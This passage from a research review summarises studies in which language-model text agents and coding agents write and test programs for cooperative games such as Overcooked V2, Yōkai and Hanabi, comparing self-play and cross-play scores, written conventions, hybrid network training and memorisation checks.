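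Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, also had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort because it more often relied on a shared convention that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 revealed the animal 0% of the time at low effort and 74% of the time at high effort.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) also found no clear benefit from extra reasoning. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people, in which a player succeeds by choosing the same answer as an unseen partner. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then picked the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the options.

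### A shared statement of principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that each developer adds to their own agent's prompt and that works like a learning rule written in words. The hand-written version rules out policies that use a signal that could just as well have a different meaning, or that assign roles two identical players could exchange.

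Text agents followed the definition well in the cat-and-dog game. The researchers paired four models in all 16 combinations, for five games each. Without the definition, average scores ranged from −1 to 7. With it, every pair scored exactly 5. With worked examples of good coordination in three other games, scores again ranged from −1 to 7.

The same definition can make agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, GPT-5.2 text agents playing with copies of themselves averaged 83 points without the definition. With it, they revealed the answer in every round and earned 50, although ten rounds are enough to establish a code. In the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, the definition discouraged the useful alphabetical code, and the average score between programs written by different models fell from 9.5 to 7.1. For code agents, the definition clearly narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play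 only in the cat-and-dog game and the game with the red arrow.

Hayler and colleagues also searched for a better text automatically:

1. A language model writes several candidate definitions.
2. Other language-model calls write programs for two of the games and revise them to comply with a definition.
3. The search scores each definition by the cross-play of the revised programs.
4. A language model edits one of the best definitions, and the search keeps the new version if it does well enough.

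After 20 rounds of editing, the search selected a single sentence telling agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast text agents did better with this sentence than with the hand-written text. Programs written by different models improved modestly, but those written in separate runs of the same model generally did not.

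### Two hours to write, test and revise

Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which combine a language model with software, called a harness, that lets it edit files and run code. They ran each model in its own company's product, such as Codex for OpenAI models and Claude Code for Anthropic models.

1. The agent starts in a new session with a written description of the game, a program template and an evaluator that plays a program with a copy of itself.
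2. It writes a program, tests it and revises it. For every revision, it records a hypothesis, the result and its reason for keeping or rejecting the change.
3. Within two hours, it selects the program that it expects to do best with independently written partners.
4. The researchers pair this program with those from other runs, for 1,024 games per pairing. The language model takes no part in these games.

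The agents never saw a cross-play score and had no access to other runs. Their tools could not reach the internet or the game's source code. The researchers also worded the prompt differently for each run, so that any convention that depended on the exact wording would fail.

The table gives cross-play scores over six runs per model. The first six rows are Overcooked V2 kitchens.

| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
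|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |
| Yōkai, 9 cards | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yōkai, 9 cards, no memory aid | 4.3 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
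| Yōkai, 16 cards | 5.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The lowest kitchen score here, 120, is higher than any specialised method's cross-play score in any of the six kitchens. In Yōkai, only GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the best specialised method, with 4.7 against Other-Play's 4.8. Without the memory aid, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also beat the human average of 5.7. A few gaps between self-play and cross-play remain. In Test-Time Wide, for example, Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with its own copy but 120 across runs.

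Some programs for the Test-Time kitchens worked out a code with their partner during play. In one written by GPT-6 Astra, the cook who knows the recipe puts markers on counters and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. It repeats signals that worked and tries others if the partner does nothing. If the signal changes after cooking has begun, the partner's half of the program treats the change as a correction and can store the unwanted dish instead of delivering it. A program by Claude Fable 5.1 weighs 17 interpretations of a partner's movements, including that they mean nothing.

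Fable's records also show how an agent can check for private conventions without playing with an unfamiliar partner. Fable wrote several alternative partners and found that some could not interpret its signal, so it made the sender change codes when the pot stayed empty. One partner, which counted markers instead of looking at their positions, remained incompatible. These partners partly substitute for a policy pool, although the same model wrote them all.

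Programs written by models from different companies also worked together. Chirra and colleagues report that, in every version of Overcooked V2 and Yōkai they tested, pairing programs from different models produced higher scores than pairing separate runs of the best specialised method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the strongest pair.

### Hanabi with and without written conventions

The programs did less well in Hanabi. In two-player cross-play, programs from the three best models scored between 19.35 and 19.50, about 5 points below high-entropy training. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit code for beliefs that depend on a long series of hints. A recurrent network can learn to track these beliefs by training on billions of moves.

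A program can, however, follow written conventions. In a second set of runs, the agents also received a guide to the first level of the H-group conventions, with worked examples. Under these conventions, a player normally discards the oldest card that has received no hints. A hint about that card may therefore mean either "play this" or "keep this", and one of GPT-6 Astra's programs treats both meanings as possible.

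| Agent | Written guide | Cross-play | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
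| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, from Astra's programs | Yes | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid, from Fable's programs | Yes | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

With the guide, Fable's programs scored 20.25 when playing with the Will-Hanabi bot, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Specialised methods had scored below 6. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs began a finesse at 43% of their opportunities with the guide, up from 0.35% without it.

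The guide helped less with the AH2AC2 bots: scores rose for two models and fell for two. The people whose games trained these bots may have used conventions beyond the first level.

### Training a network towards the program

The hybrid method combines a program's conventions with a neural network's skill. It trains a recurrent network by high-entropy self-play and adds a penalty when the network departs from the program:

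$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\pi^i_\theta\!\left(a^i_{t,\text{code}}\mid\tau^i_t\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$ is the usual self-play loss, $a^i_{t,\text{code}}$ is the action that the program would take for player $i$ at step $t$, and $\lambda=0.2$. The penalty is zero if the network is certain to take the program's action. If it gives that action a probability of 0.5, the penalty is $0.2\times0.69\approx0.14$. The network can still take a different action if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

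The program supplies an action for every position the network reaches, so training needs no further calls to a language model. Some earlier methods needed a language model to guide individual actions, and another required programmers to code the conventions by hand.

The hybrids nearly matched the best specialised agents in cross-play and had the highest scores with both kinds of bot. They scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot did with a copy of itself. The hybrids' advantage over the programs alone shrank with more players. In five-player games with the Will-Hanabi bot, the network trained towards GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 20.03, below the programs' own 20.91.

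### Newer models or repeated testing

Both newer models and repeated testing contributed to the improvement since the tests by Hayler and colleagues. To separate the two effects, Chirra and colleagues had three of their models write programs in a single answer, without any testing, for ten games: the six kitchens, three versions of Yōkai, and Hanabi. GPT-6 Astra's programs beat the strongest specialised method in every game except Hanabi.

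After testing, the final programs beat the single answers in 25 of 30 comparisons. In Demo Cook Simple, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 88 to 174. The first program an agent submitted for testing beat the single answer in only eight comparisons, so the harness alone does not explain the gain. More tests did not guarantee a better result. Claude Fable 5.1's programs usually did better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Fable ran about eight official tests per game and Sol ran about 25.

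When the researchers instead prompted for the highest self-play score, more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores but a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. More capable models therefore also make better use of private conventions, unless the designer asks them to prepare for unfamiliar partners.

The two papers used different games, so the comparison is indirect, and neither reports the new coding agents' scores in the nine small games. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both papers, and its results varied with the setting. As a text agent, it rarely gave up points to reveal the animal in the cat-and-dog game. In the Grounded Coordination Simple kitchen, which poses a similar choice, its single-answer programs scored 130 in both self-play and cross-play. The kitchen may be easier because revealing a recipe loses 5 points and a correct dish earns 20, whereas revealing the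 animal loses 5 of the 10 points at stake.

### Shared pretraining and prior knowledge

As with R3D2, separate runs of one language model start from the same weights, so they may make the same arbitrary choices. Models from different companies probably learned from much of the same public text, so they may share some of these choices too. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge may help their programs coordinate, but point out that people also rely on a common understanding when they meet strangers.

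Aharon and colleagues provide independent evidence of such common habits from tests of more than 20 models. Models from the same family matched each other's answers more often because their answers varied less. The models tended to rely on the order of the options or choose a central one. In one of the two sets of questions, people coordinated clearly better than the models by using cultural associations, so several models may agree on an answer that a person would not choose. The models matched or exceeded people's results when asked for the answer most culturally relevant to humans.

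Shared labels could also help separate runs coordinate. Chirra and colleagues reworded the prompts but do not report shuffling the numbers assigned to recipes or actions between runs. One of Fable's programs for Test-Time Simple always signals recipe 0 on the top counter and recipe 1 on one or both of the lower ones. Another run that sees the same numbers could easily choose the same starting code. Treutlein and colleagues' label-free game would rule this out by relabelling the game for each designer. Programs that change codes during play might still coordinate after relabelling, but this needs to be tested.

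To check whether the models had memorised the benchmarks, Chirra and colleagues asked them about Overcooked V2 and had another language model grade the answers. GPT-6 Astra named none of the six kitchens and scored 10% overall, while Claude Fable 5.1 named all six and scored 66%. No model could draw a kitchen exactly. Since Astra's programs did about as well as Fable's, remembered solutions are unlikely to explain the results.

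The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. The table compares the coding agents with ordinary PPO.

| Agent | Block Grid, self-play | Block Grid, cross-play | Pipeline Cook, self-play | Pipeline Cook, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 90 | 31 | 80 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 45 | 64 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 | 69 | 77 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 | 81 | 77 |
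| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 | 80 | 75 |

No model could have memorised solutions to these kitchens. But the models could still write similar code or choose between equally good options in the same way, so their runs are not necessarily independent.

Prior knowledge probably matters more in Hanabi. Without the guide, the four models tested earned 83% to 89% of the points on questions about the H-group conventions, but only 42% to 75% on worked examples. Fable's score of 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot is therefore weak evidence that a model can derive human conventions from the rules, since Fable may have learned some of them in training.

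### Capable models, paid access and missing human tests

Less capable models did much worse. In Test-Time Simple, the four leading models scored from 155 to 172 in cross-play, while five others scored from 8 to 95. Written conventions can even make a weak model's programs score lower. GPT-5.6 Luna's Hanabi programs averaged 13.82 in self-play without the conventions and 1.54 with them.

The leading models are available only through their companies' paid services. Chirra and colleagues estimate that two subscriptions, at about \$200 a month each, are enough to repeat their experiments, but note that these prices are heavily subsidised. A company can also withdraw a model. Hayler and colleagues had to replace Grok 4.1 Fast in a later experiment because it was no longer supported. A finished program can still run after the model that wrote it is withdrawn, because it doesn't use the model.

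Neither paper tested its agents with human partners. The Will-Hanabi bot follows written rules more consistently than people might. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.
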